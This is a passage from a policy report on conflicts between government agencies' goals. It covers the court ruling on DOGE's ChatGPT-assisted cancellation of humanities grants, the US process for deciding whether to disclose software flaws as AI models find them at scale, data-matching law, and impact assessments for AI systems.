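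The 1,057 grants marked as DEI may include some that the endowment's own staff had flagged, and McMahon does not say how many were marked because of ChatGPT alone. Fox's keyword search would also have caught many of them. It would probably have missed the grant for the Boston Pops tapes, but DOGE could still have cancelled it without a DEI label, as it did with hundreds of others.

DOGE did not need a language model to meet its schedule either. If a person takes five minutes to read a description and write one sentence about it, two people could get through 1,160 descriptions in about six working days. Fox and Cavanaugh had almost three weeks between their first meeting with the endowment and the first notices. The model saved little staff time compared with Robodebt, where software replaced years of work by compliance officers.

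ChatGPT made more difference to the reasons given for cancelling grants. The endowment's staff knew the grants and had found no connection to DEI in those they rated not applicable. A person who had to write a reason for cancelling the concert tapes grant might have noticed that there wasn't one, but ChatGPT wrote a fluent sentence anyway. Because every entry had a reason beside it, the list looked as if someone had considered each grant individually.

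ChatGPT's explanations later helped the people who sued. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. After McMahon ordered it to produce the rest, it handed over about 3,700 more, including material on the keyword searches and the use of AI. She found that in hundreds of cases, ChatGPT's explanation showed that it had flagged a grant solely because the project involved a particular race, sex or other protected trait. Fox's keyword list was already strong evidence of discrimination, but the explanations linked that discrimination to individual grants.

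### Why the model's answers counted as the government's

The government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. Fox called its answers an "intermediary step".

McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question, decided what a yes would mean and adopted the answers. She wrote that a model's classifications are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" when the government adopts them in an official action. Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason. Fox also defended some of ChatGPT's reasons under oath. He agreed that the Colfax documentary was DEI because it was "focused on a singular race", and said he had done nothing to stop ChatGPT from discriminating by race.

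Her ruling is based on DOGE's aim of finding and removing disfavored ideas, not on ChatGPT's mistakes, though she thought many of its labels were incoherent. A more accurate model would have found those ideas more reliably, and careful human review would have had the same purpose. This is close to Mökander and Schroeder's worry about AI that works "too well".

She found that the cancellations were unlawful on three grounds:

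- **Free speech.** The grants pay for scholars' own speech, not the government's. A new administration may set different priorities for future grants, but it may not withdraw existing ones because it dislikes the views they express or associates them with its predecessor.
- **Equal protection.** DOGE used race, ethnicity, religion, sex and sexual orientation to select grants. The Constitution requires a very strong justification for this, and the government had none.
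- **Lack of authority.** Congress gave power over the grants to the endowment's chair. The government had itself told the Supreme Court, in another case, that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory".

The second and third grounds would not apply in every case. If McDonald had made the decisions himself, the argument about DOGE's authority would have been much weaker, but the free speech problem would have remained.

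### The government's arguments

The strongest argument for the cancellations is that voters elected a president who promised different priorities, and no government has to pay for every kind of speech. A federal regulation lets agencies end a grant that no longer serves "program goals or agency priorities". The Supreme Court has also upheld limits on what grantees may do with public money, including a rule against promoting abortion in a federal family-planning program.

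McMahon answered that Congress had set the limits in those cases, but here it had told the endowment to support the subjects DOGE was targeting. The regulation applies only "to the extent authorized by law". The government also said it was rewarding merit and reducing waste, and DOGE announced savings of $163 million. But nobody at DOGE had compared the merit of the projects, and a grant's subject is little indication of whether the money is wasted.

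McDonald testified that he had made the final decision, and government lawyers argued the same. That was hard to reconcile with his email, and he could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others.

They also argued that the dispute was about contracts and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. This may be their best argument on appeal. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court sided at least partly with the government on where people should challenge cancelled grants. McMahon thought those orders did not cover constitutional claims like these, which the Court of Federal Claims has no power to decide.

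### What the endowment has restored

The court ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices and barred it from cancelling the grants again on similar grounds. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, but ACLS told grantees that the government still had to comply during the appeal and that they should file their reinstatement papers by 13 July. The endowment has begun restoring the grants, according to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

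Restoring a grant does not necessarily mean paying it. McMahon barred the government from using the cancellations as a reason to spend the money elsewhere, but did not order any immediate payments. In a separate case in August, an appeals court blocked a freeze on thousands of grants at the Environmental Protection Agency and other agencies, but similarly said that agencies can't be forced to pay out the grants, according to *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (Guillén, 2026).

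Some of the damage is also hard to repair with money. Several scholars said they had taken leave from teaching or turned down other work because their grants required it or they were relying on the income. One had planned a year of research on a 1962 temple theft, and DOGE cancelled her grant four weeks before the year was to start. Even if the endowment pays her now, she may have to arrange another year away from her university.

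The ruling also covers only grants that the endowment had already awarded. The groups that sued had also challenged the endowment's staff cuts and program closures, but McMahon dismissed those claims in 2025, partly because the groups had not shown the kind of injury that would let them sue. ACLS is pursuing those claims in a separate appeal.

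## Software flaws: intelligence gathering against cyber defence

The head of the humanities endowment could object to DOGE's list of grants, but nobody had to act on his objection. When the US government finds a software flaw that the public does not know about, however, agencies with conflicting interests have a standing procedure for weighing those interests together before anyone acts. Officials call the interests "equities" and the procedure an equities process.

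An intelligence agency can use a software flaw to get into a foreign government's computers, but the same software usually runs in hospitals, banks and public offices at home. If the agency reports the flaw, the manufacturer can issue a patch to fix it, and the agency will probably lose its way in. If the agency keeps the flaw secret, everyone who uses the software stays exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. The National Security Agency (NSA) has an interest in both choices because it spies on foreign communications and also helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, is responsible for defense.

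### The cost of keeping a flaw secret

The best-known example is EternalBlue, a set of hacking tools built around a flaw in Microsoft Windows. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (Gaudion, 2024) recounts that the US government had known about the flaw for several years without telling Microsoft. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked the tools in early 2017. Attackers then used them in WannaCry, attributed to North Korea, and NotPetya, attributed to Russia. Together, the two attacks cost governments and companies billions of dollars. The US government has never acknowledged its role, but Microsoft and others concluded that the tools came from the NSA. Microsoft had issued a patch two months before WannaCry, but many organizations had not installed it.

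When an agency leaves a software flaw unreported, the harm to others comes from inaction and the risk builds up over time, whereas in the threshold model the harm comes from an intervention. Suppose a flaw is worth $10 million a year to an intelligence agency, and a hostile group that obtained it would do $100 million of damage. If the group has a 5 percent chance of obtaining it each year, the expected annual damage is $5 million, and the government as a whole gains by keeping the flaw secret. At 20 percent, the expected damage is $20 million, and the government should report the flaw. The agency's own results would show a $10 million gain from keeping it in both cases. Over five years, the chance that the group obtains the flaw is 23 percent at the lower rate and 67 percent at the higher one.

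### How the board decides

The U.S. government published its current rules in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosure the default. An agency that wants to keep a flaw secret has to show an overriding interest in using it for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

An Equities Review Board meets monthly. Its members come from the Departments of Defense, Justice, State, the Treasury, Homeland Security, Energy and Commerce, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), and the White House budget office. A White House official directs the process. The NSA, which sits on the board as part of the Defense Department, also runs the secretariat.

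An agency that finds a new flaw sends the secretariat a description, a list of the affected products, and a recommendation to disclose or keep it. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. Any agency that claims an interest has five business days to accept the recommendation or object. If one objects, it has seven more to work out a solution with the agency that found the flaw. Any remaining dispute goes to the board, which votes if it can't reach consensus. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council, where the president's senior advisers settle disputes between departments.

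The charter lists questions for the board to consider. The defensive questions are how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm they could do, and whether users would install a patch. The intelligence questions are how useful the flaw is against important targets and whether the agency has another way to get the same information. The board also considers relations with industry and with allies. The charter gives no weights or scores for these considerations, so the outcome depends on judgment.

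The board can also choose a middle course, by limiting how agencies use the flaw or by telling some users how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw itself. If the board decides on disclosure, the agency should tell the manufacturer within seven business days where possible. The board has to reconsider a decision to keep a flaw secret every year.

### Exemptions and the published count

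Some flaws never reach the board. The charter exempts flaws covered by agreements with foreign or private partners, such as a contract with a company that sold the government a hacking tool and insisted on secrecy. It also exempts some sensitive operations, described in a classified annex. Agencies must tell the board how many flaws they have exempted.

The public knows much less. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. Ten of them were reconsiderations from earlier years and 29 were new submissions, so the reviews do sometimes lead to disclosure. The law also requires ODNI to publish how many of the disclosed flaws manufacturers have patched, but ODNI reported that this number was unknown. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, ODNI should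 have published these counts for every year since 2018, but had released only those for 2023.

It is hard to judge how the board balances the two goals from the 39 disclosures alone, without the number of flaws the government kept. The board disclosed about nine in ten flaws if it considered 43, but one in ten if it considered 390. ODNI has to give Congress's intelligence committees the number submitted and the number excluded, but that report is classified.

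### How well it protects the defenders' interests

The process fixes a problem in the earlier cases, where decision-makers lacked important information. HMRC's approval board did not know that the department had dropped its payroll check, and Cabinet never heard that two Australian departments had disagreed about the law. Under the charter, if the agency that finds a flaw submits it, CISA's parent department hears about it within days and can force a discussion. An agency that loses the decision can also appeal to officials with authority over both sides.

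The intelligence side does not automatically have the votes, because the members with the clearest interest in keeping flaws secret (Defense, Justice, the CIA and ODNI) are only four of ten. But most members have mixed interests, and some of the groups that flaws harm have no seat. WannaCry disrupted hospitals, yet the health department is not a permanent member and can take part only when it claims an interest in a particular flaw. Software companies and the public have no representative.

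Gaudion's concerns include narrow membership, large exemptions, agencies that interpret the submission rules differently, and weak enforcement. The process is also an executive policy, which a president can change or ignore more easily than a statute. Congress considered writing it into law but required only reports instead. When the board gets a decision wrong, secrecy usually keeps the people harmed from finding out.

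Defenders of keeping flaws secret argue that intelligence agencies can't do their work without some of them, and that rival governments won't give theirs up. Using existing flaws also lets the police read a suspect's encrypted messages without requiring companies to weaken encryption for everyone. Michael Daniel, White House cybersecurity coordinator under President Obama, has said the stockpile is much smaller than people imagine. IBTimes UK's *NSA will continue to disclose zero-day bugs under Trump... for now* reports his view and that of Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, formerly of the NSA and its British counterpart, who called the process "broken". Daniel may well be right about the numbers, but outsiders can't check them, and EternalBlue showed that a single flaw can do enormous damage.

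### What changes when AI finds the flaws

People used to find these flaws slowly, but AI models now find them in large numbers. In spring 2026, the AI company Anthropic started a program called Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations its model Claude Mythos Preview to help them secure their software. Aspen Digital, a policy program, summarizes Anthropic's figures for more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

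| Flaws in open-source projects, May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the model found | 23,019 |
| Confirmed as real and of high or critical severity | 1,587 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | about 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough. Many of the reports were recent, so the number of patches has probably risen since, and Anthropic did not publish the underlying data. The equities process was built for far smaller numbers. If an agency submitted 1,587 serious flaws in a year, a board that meets monthly would have to consider about 132 at each meeting.

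Attackers have become faster too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing the pace of both finding and exploiting flaws. Aspen Digital cites a tracker that puts the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack at less than a day. Organizations take a median of 43 days to fully fix flaws that attackers are known to use, up from 32.

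Two governments that run similar models on the same code will probably find many of the same flaws, which raises the yearly chance that someone else will discover a flaw one of them has kept secret. In the invented example, a rise from 5 to 20 percent reversed the decision. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how intelligence agencies may find that defenders have already fixed the flaws they were counting on. However, an agency whose model can easily find new flaws loses less when it discloses one.

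Intelligence officials could argue that disclosure protects people less than it used to, since attackers can study a patch and strike before most users install it. That is a good reason to coordinate the patch's release with the manufacturer and perhaps delay it briefly, but not to keep a flaw secret for years if a rival's model is likely to find it anyway.

Private laboratories now also know about many flaws before the government does. The charter applies to agencies, so a company like Anthropic decides for itself whom to tell and how quickly.

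### What agencies are known to do with the models

Little is on record about how US agencies use these models. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, relayed reports in spring 2026 that the NSA was using Mythos, even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The White House budget office was examining safeguards for a modified version but said it was not giving agencies access to anything. None of this establishes whether the NSA used the model to attack or to defend, or whether it submitted any flaws it found to the board.

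Intelligence agencies very likely want such tools. In *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model*, Uren (2026) argued that finding flaws is a core skill of the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, and that both "simply must have" models that speed it up. He wanted every US laboratory to supply them with versions without the usual safeguards, for both attack and defense.

The June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the NSA's director the job of deciding which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The confidentiality and nondisclosure terms for this access presumably protect the developer's secrets, but the charter's exemption for partner agreements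 makes their wording important. A broad agreement might prevent flaws that an agency found with the model from reaching the board.

### Gold Eagle

The same order directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. The White House (2026) announced it in July as Gold Eagle and said the clearinghouse had already begun receiving reports. It is supposed to stop organizations from duplicating each other's searches, confirm which reported flaws are real, and get the most urgent patches to the people who need them. Participation is voluntary. Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs and does not order companies to make them, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) points out.

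The Treasury leads the project. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, lists CISA and the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) as joint managers. Reports go through VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon University runs and CISA already uses to tell manufacturers about flaws.

Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which partly explains why the Treasury is in charge. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) quotes several experts who dislike the arrangement. Alex Stamos, a security executive, said that Congress had given this job to CISA and that the administration should restore the agency's lost staff and partnerships instead of creating something new. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in disclosing software flaws, said the Treasury has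 neither the mission nor the relationships with researchers. She thought a clearinghouse could be valuable if it filtered out duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected, but doubted that Carnegie Mellon's team had enough analysts. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers.

The equities board decides whether to disclose a flaw, while Gold Eagle tries to speed up repairs on the assumption that flaws will be disclosed. The equities charter also exempts from review flaws that come from outside researchers and are meant for quick disclosure, an exemption that probably covers most of what Gold Eagle receives.

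The two overlap in the time between a report and a patch. The NSA advises on the clearinghouse, and its parent department helps manage it. Neither the executive order nor the White House announcement mentions the equities process or forbids using a reported flaw for spying before it is patched. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised to "relentlessly patch vulnerabilities", but a company deciding whether to report a flaw would have more reason to trust a written rule. Companies that suspect the NSA will use their reports for spying can send them to the manufacturer instead.

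### Proposals for reform

Daniel once defended the process, but in September 2026 Daniel and Jason Healey argued in *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) that the coming flood of AI-discovered flaws requires changes to how the government keeps flaws for offensive operations. The security company Rapid7 has also called for updates to the process, more money for public databases of flaws, and standard reports from AI laboratories on what their models can do.

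Gaudion would leave the process in the executive branch but have the intelligence agencies' inspector general audit the stockpile. An auditor with access to secret files could check whether agencies submit the flaws they should and whether the exemptions have grown too large, which the published count does not show. However, an audit comes after the decision and would not make the board faster.

Melissa Hathaway puts more emphasis on repair in an article summarized by Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026). She calls for coordinating patches on a large scale and steadily investing in tools that fix flaws automatically. If patches are the bottleneck, this may protect more people than any change to the board's rules. But faster repair shortens the useful life of every flaw the intelligence agencies keep secret, so it won't remove the conflict.

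To connect the old process with the new clearinghouse, the government could forbid agencies to use any flaw they learn about through Gold Eagle until the manufacturer has issued a patch, unless they had already found it independently and submitted it to the board. It could also publish the number of flaws agencies keep secret each year, perhaps after a delay. A foreign government could learn very little from the total about which software to fix.

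### Using the same model for other conflicts

An equities process could work for other conflicts between mandates, but agencies would have to apply it to systems rather than individual cases. No board could consider 23,794 families one at a time, but one could review a proposal to match benefit claims with travel records, including the threshold, the checks before a payment stops, and the expected number of false positives. The board would review the system again after any important change, such as the one HMRC made to its payroll check.

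The default outcome matters as much as the meeting. For tax records, the default would be confidentiality. ICE would have to show why it needed the addresses, and the IRS would present its estimate of the lost revenue. A formal process would have made it harder for Treasury officials to go around the IRS staff who objected, but a president who wanted the arrests could still have overruled the IRS.

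The charter's procedure alone would not have helped the foreign students, because no agency has the job of defending liberty. A government that copied the equities process would need to give somebody that job, along with access to the secret files and a right to appeal.

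## Checks before deployment: data agreements, consultation and impact assessments

Governments already require agencies to complete checks before they share data or start using a system. A check protects another agency's goal if the deploying agency has to state how the system will harm that goal, or if somebody outside the agency can refuse. Few rules meet both conditions, and the strictest ones concern wildlife rather than software.

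### Written agreements for data matching

In 1977 the US department then responsible for welfare compared its benefit records with the federal payroll to find government employees who were receiving money improperly. *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (Ortiz, 2022), a report for Congress, describes this as one of the first well-known federal matches. Congress regulated the practice with the *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988*.

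Before an agency can match another agency's records, the two must sign an agreement. The agreement must state the match's purpose and legal authority, describe the records, report any assessment of their accuracy, and justify the match with "a specific estimate of any savings". The US health department's guidelines, HHS (2016), also require officials to explain why a match is better than other ways of getting the same information.

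Each participating agency needs a Data Integrity Board of senior officials, including its inspector general if it has one. Both agencies' boards must approve the agreement, normally after seeing a cost-benefit analysis. An agreement lasts up to 18 months, and a board can renew it without further review only if the match will continue unchanged. The agreement must describe how the agency verifies its matches, so HMRC could not have dropped its payroll check so quietly under this rule.

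The Act also restricts what an agency does with a match. The agency may not cut a benefit until an employee has independently verified the information and the recipient has had a chance to contest it. For income, the employee must confirm "the period or periods when the individual actually had" the money, which is the evidence that Robodebt lacked. In the threshold model, verification restores some of the staff cost that software removes. Congress loosened these rules in 1990. A board can now waive verification for some simple kinds of data if it is highly confident in them, and programs can set a notice period shorter than the original 30 days.

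Either board can reject the agreement, and the agency that supplies the records must withhold them if it has reason to believe the other agency is breaking the rules. An agency can appeal a rejection to the director of the White House budget office, who may approve the match if it is lawful, cost effective and in the public interest. The approval takes effect only 30 days after the director reports it to Congress. As in the equities process for software flaws, someone with authority over both agencies can settle the dispute, but here Congress receives a record of the override.

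The Act does less to make agencies state the cost to others. Suppose a benefits agency expects to spend $5 million matching tax records and recover $50 million. The match looks very cost effective. But if it also leads people to withhold $60 million in taxes, the government as a whole loses $15 million, and the Act doesn't specifically require the analysis to include that loss. Ortiz notes that the budget office advises agencies to consider the cost of not running a match.

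The Act's biggest weakness is its narrow scope. It covers only matches that check eligibility for federal benefits, recover debts under those programs, or compare federal personnel and payroll records, and it protects only citizens and permanent residents. So it did not apply when ICE ran foreign students' names through a police index, or when the IRS looked up addresses for ICE. The Act also exempts matches for tax administration and for investigations of named people.

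Agencies have disagreed about what the Act covers. Ortiz cites a 2014 report in which three of seven agencies thought it applied only to comparisons of whole databases, not to looking up one applicant at a time. The budget office used to combine the boards' reports for Congress, but Congress ended that requirement in the 1990s.

### Purpose limitation in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organizations, including public authorities, to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars them from later using the data in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. Officials judge compatibility by considering how closely the old and new purposes are linked, how sensitive the data are, and how the new use could affect the people concerned. Section 6103 of the US tax code is stricter, but it protects only tax information.

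In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice applied an earlier version of these rules to two Romanian agencies. The tax authority had given self-employed people's declared incomes to the health insurance fund, which then demanded unpaid contributions. The court ruled that the agencies could not share and use this data without telling the people concerned.

Data protection authorities are independent of the deploying agency and can order it to stop using data. But they protect the people whose data is used, and the tests for whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose don't include a tax office's interest in keeping taxpayers' trust. Parliaments can also authorize new uses by law. The UK, which kept much the same rules after leaving the EU, used the Digital Economy Act to authorize HMRC's travel checks.

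### Silos of data and silos of goals

The US government moved in the opposite direction in March 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025) gave agency heads 30 days to rescind or change guidance that kept agencies from sharing unclassified data to find waste, fraud and abuse. It also required them to give designated officials "full and prompt access" to their records, as far as the law allowed. The order's title refers to eliminating "information silos", meaning data that other agencies cannot reach.

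Some of these silos only waste money. For example, a department may keep paying a dead person's pension because it cannot see another department's death records. The order is a reasonable response to such cases, but it doesn't cover what agencies should do when their goals conflict.

A goal silo exists when one agency is responsible for a goal and other agencies can undermine that goal without affecting their own results. The IRS is responsible for tax compliance, and ICE's arrest figures don't change when immigrants stop filing returns. When the IRS sent ICE the addresses, it opened a data silo, but the goal silo remained. In the threshold model, easier access to data lowers c but doesn't change e, so an agency that gains access to more data will act on weaker cases unless something else restrains it.

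An agency can also pursue its goals in isolation even when its data is not siloed. HMRC held both the Child Benefit files and the payroll records, but it did not directly measure how its travel checks affected families.

Opening a goal silo means telling an agency about the harm it causes. For example, the IRS would estimate how many people had stopped filing tax returns, and ICE would have to publish that figure beside its arrest numbers, neither of which requires personal data.

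POGO, a watchdog group, argues that the order helps the administration deport people at the expense of privacy. In December 2025, a member of Congress introduced *H.R. 6749* to write the order into law. The sharing has also spread beyond tax records. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reports that a judge let the health department proceed with a plan to share aid recipients' information with Homeland Security and other agencies because the nonprofits that sued had not shown irreparable harm.

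### Matching voters with Social Security records

Five days after the order on silos, President Trump signed another telling agencies to help states check voters' citizenship. Homeland Security already ran SAVE, a service that state and local offices used to check the immigration status of people applying for benefits. On 15 May 2025 the department signed a letter agreement with the Social Security Administration to add Social Security records to SAVE, and the new version went live a week later.

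A state can now upload a list of voters for data matching, with their names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. The system searches the Social Security files for each person and either confirms that the voter is a citizen or requests more information. If it still cannot confirm citizenship, the state has to ask the voter for proof.

Social Security's files can be out of date and may still list a naturalized citizen as a foreigner. In June 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), found that officials knew the citizenship data were unreliable. States had used the system to cancel some citizens' voter registrations.

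The Privacy Act requires agencies to publish a notice and allow at least 30 days for comments before they put records to a new use. Homeland Security published its notice more than five months after the launch and declared the changes effective immediately. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan wrote that the agencies had therefore failed to consider people who gave Social Security their information, or did not update it, without knowing how the government would use it. She set the new system aside.

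In September the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), suspended her ruling while the case continues. The unsigned opinion relies on a 1996 immigration law that bars officials from restricting the exchange of citizenship or immigration status information with Homeland Security, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. The justices thought the law probably overrides the privacy rules. If they keep that view, the Social Security Administration could not refuse to share citizenship data on privacy grounds. The reasoning may not extend to the IRS addresses, because an address is not obviously information about someone's immigration status.

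### Consulting the agency responsible for the other goal

Under the US Endangered Species Act, the agency responsible for the threatened goal estimates the harm itself. Before a federal agency builds, funds or permits a project that may affect a protected species, it must consult one of two federal wildlife agencies. If the project is likely to harm the species, the wildlife agency writes an opinion on whether the project would jeopardize the species' survival and, if so, suggests any available alternatives.

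The agency behind the project still makes the final decision, but it risks losing in court if it ignores the opinion. A committee of senior officials can grant an exemption. After the government listed the northern spotted owl as threatened in 1990, the Forest Service had to consult wildlife officials about logging that might affect the bird.

Under a similar rule, the IRS would have forecast how many fewer tax returns people would file if it granted ICE's request. The forecast might have been too high, since agencies tend to exaggerate threats to their own work, but officials would have had an estimate to debate.

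J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman tested whether this kind of pressure works in *Public Agencies as Lobbyists* (2005), a study of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licenses private hydroelectric dams and had long favored power generation over fish. In 1986 Congress told the commission to give environmental goals equal consideration and required it to accept recommendations from federal and state wildlife agencies or explain why it would not. DeShazo and Freeman concluded that lobbying by other agencies made the commission take its environmental duties more seriously. Their evidence comes from one commission that decides on licenses one at a time, in a public process. It may not apply to software that handles thousands of cases and whose error rates only one agency knows.

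The duty to consult can be weak or strong. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), Freeman and Jim Rossi surveyed the tools that US agencies use to coordinate. At the weak end, an agency may choose to ask another for its opinion. Congress can make the consultation compulsory, require a public reply, or require the agency to follow the advice unless it has a good reason not to. At the strong end, the agency cannot act unless the other agrees.

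Freeman and Rossi also covered joint rulemaking, in which two agencies write one set of rules together, and memoranda of understanding, which are written promises between agencies. Agencies use memoranda constantly because memoranda are quick to write, but outsiders can seldom enforce them in court. The IRS broke the conditions in its memorandum with ICE.

### Charging for the burden on courts

The UK's Justice Impact Test requires departments to work out what a new policy will cost the justice system. Officials check, for instance, whether a proposal creates an offence or a right of appeal, and estimate how many more cases it will bring to courts and tribunals. They also consider its effect on legal aid and prison places. The Ministry of Justice normally expects the department behind the proposal to cover the extra cost.

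This is close to the charge for e in the threshold model, but the test counts only spending by courts, prisons and related services, not what an innocent person spends on an appeal.

Suppose such a charge had applied to Robodebt, 1 percent of the 433,000 people had appealed, and each appeal had cost the tribunals A$2,000. The bill would have been about A$8.7 million, or half of one percent of the A$1.7 billion that the government expected to save. A charge this small would not have stopped the scheme. Forecasting the appeals might have done more good than the charge, because officials would have had to ask how many people would appeal and how many would win, and an honest answer to the second question would have raised the legal problem.

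### Impact assessments for AI

An impact assessment is a written review of a system's likely effects, made before an agency uses it. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued a memorandum on how agencies should use AI. The memorandum applies stricter rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Examples include systems that detect benefit fraud or assess the risk posed by foreign visitors.

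Before using such a system, an agency has to describe its purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its direct costs and any expected savings, and its possible effects on "privacy, civil rights, and civil liberties". The list does not include other agencies' goals. An assessment of a customs model could therefore cover the price of the software and the extra duty it would raise without mentioning delays at factories waiting for parts.

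A reviewer who did not help develop the system must comment on the assessment, but the reviewer works for the same agency, as does the official who accepts the risk. The memorandum encourages agencies to choose an official who is accountable for the mission's outcome, so the person with the strongest interest in the system's success may decide whether its risks are acceptable.

Each agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency then has to report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and publish a summary. According to the White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025), these officers are now supposed to be "change agents and AI advocates". Someone in that role will probably judge more requirements to be unacceptable impediments than an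 auditor would.

Under the memorandum's one strict rule, an agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum requirements. Agencies had a year to comply.

Canada has required an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated decisions since 2019. Departments fill in a questionnaire about the system and the decisions it supports. They have to rate, among other things, how a decision will affect people's rights, health and economic interests, how long the effects will last, and whether they can be reversed. They also answer a question about the sustainability of ecosystems, which is mostly another department's responsibility.

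The answers produce a score that places the system on one of four levels. If a department does well enough on the questions about safeguards, the score drops by 15 percent. For example, the reduction lowers a score of 55 percent to about 47 percent, which moves the system from the third level to the second, where the rules are lighter. A system on the highest level needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers with authority across the government. However, the department that wants the system answers the questions that decide its level.

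The EU's version is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of its AI Act. Before public bodies use most kinds of high-risk AI, they must describe how and how often they will use it and which groups it is likely to affect. They must also identify the "specific risks of harm" to those groups, say how people will oversee the system, and explain what they will do if harm occurs, including how they will handle complaints. They must then send the results to a regulator, but they don't need its approval.

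| | United States | Canada | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers fixed rules and plain data matching | No | Yes, if they support a decision about someone | Generally no |
| Must state the cost to other agencies' goals | No | Only where they overlap with the listed effects | Only where they overlap with people's rights |
| Who can refuse before use | Officials of the same agency | Ministers, at the highest level | Nobody outside the body using it |

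The row on fixed rules matters for the cases in earlier sections because the US memorandum excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". Robodebt, HMRC's travel checks, the IRS address match and the student police match all used such rules, so an assessment modeled on this memorandum would have missed all four. Only Canada's form would clearly have applied to a scheme like Robodebt. Customs models that use machine learning could also fall outside the European assessment, because under the Act's preamble, AI used in the administrative work of tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement.

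The European assessment is not yet required. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the rules for most uses of this kind will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Agencies may have longer to assess software they already use. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's commentary on the draft amendment, gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 for systems already on the market, a date set by the original Act.

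EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, notes that the assessment survived pressure to weaken or remove it. But an agency may refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating that work, and EDRi worries that officials will use this shortcut to consider only data protection. A privacy assessment of a student visa check, for instance, could cover who sees a student's file but not whether the check discourages students from speaking.

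### Registers and inventories

Other agencies can object to a system only if they know about it. The US memorandum requires agencies to list their uses of AI at least once a year and publish the list. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The definition of AI also excludes fixed rules, so an agency can leave out its largest data match if it runs on them.

Canada published its first government-wide register of AI systems in November 2025. It covers 409 systems from 42 departments and agencies, and records what each system does, who developed and uses it, where its data come from, and what results it has produced. About 350 of the systems (86 percent) are for internal use. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analyzed all 409 and sorted the descriptions by what each contained about the software, the organization around it, and the judgment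 of the people using it.

Das and colleagues found that the register omits much of the human work around AI, such as how staff use their discretion, what training they need, and how they handle uncertain results. They think it presents AI as a reliable tool rather than as a source of decisions that people might want to contest. They studied how departments described their systems, not how the systems work, so a department with a short entry may still have considered these matters.

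The entry on data sources could still help, because a tax office could search the register for systems that use its records and ask what those systems are for. The register would be more useful if it also listed each system's false positive rate, the agencies whose goals the system might affect, and an official to whom those agencies can object.

### The price of asking first

All of these checks take time. A new match under the US Act cannot begin for at least 60 days after the boards approve it, to give the budget office, Congress and the public time to review it. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, often use matches to find fraud. Officials from four of their offices told GAO, Congress's auditor, that the slow process and the need for a board's approval discouraged them from matching. In 2016, Congress exempted matches by inspectors general.

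One can estimate the cost of the delay. If a match would save $12 million a year, waiting 60 days costs about $2 million. If a faulty version would do $20 million of damage, the wait is worthwhile as long as the review has more than a one in ten chance of preventing that damage. The same 60 days would be a waste for a small match that could do little harm to anyone.

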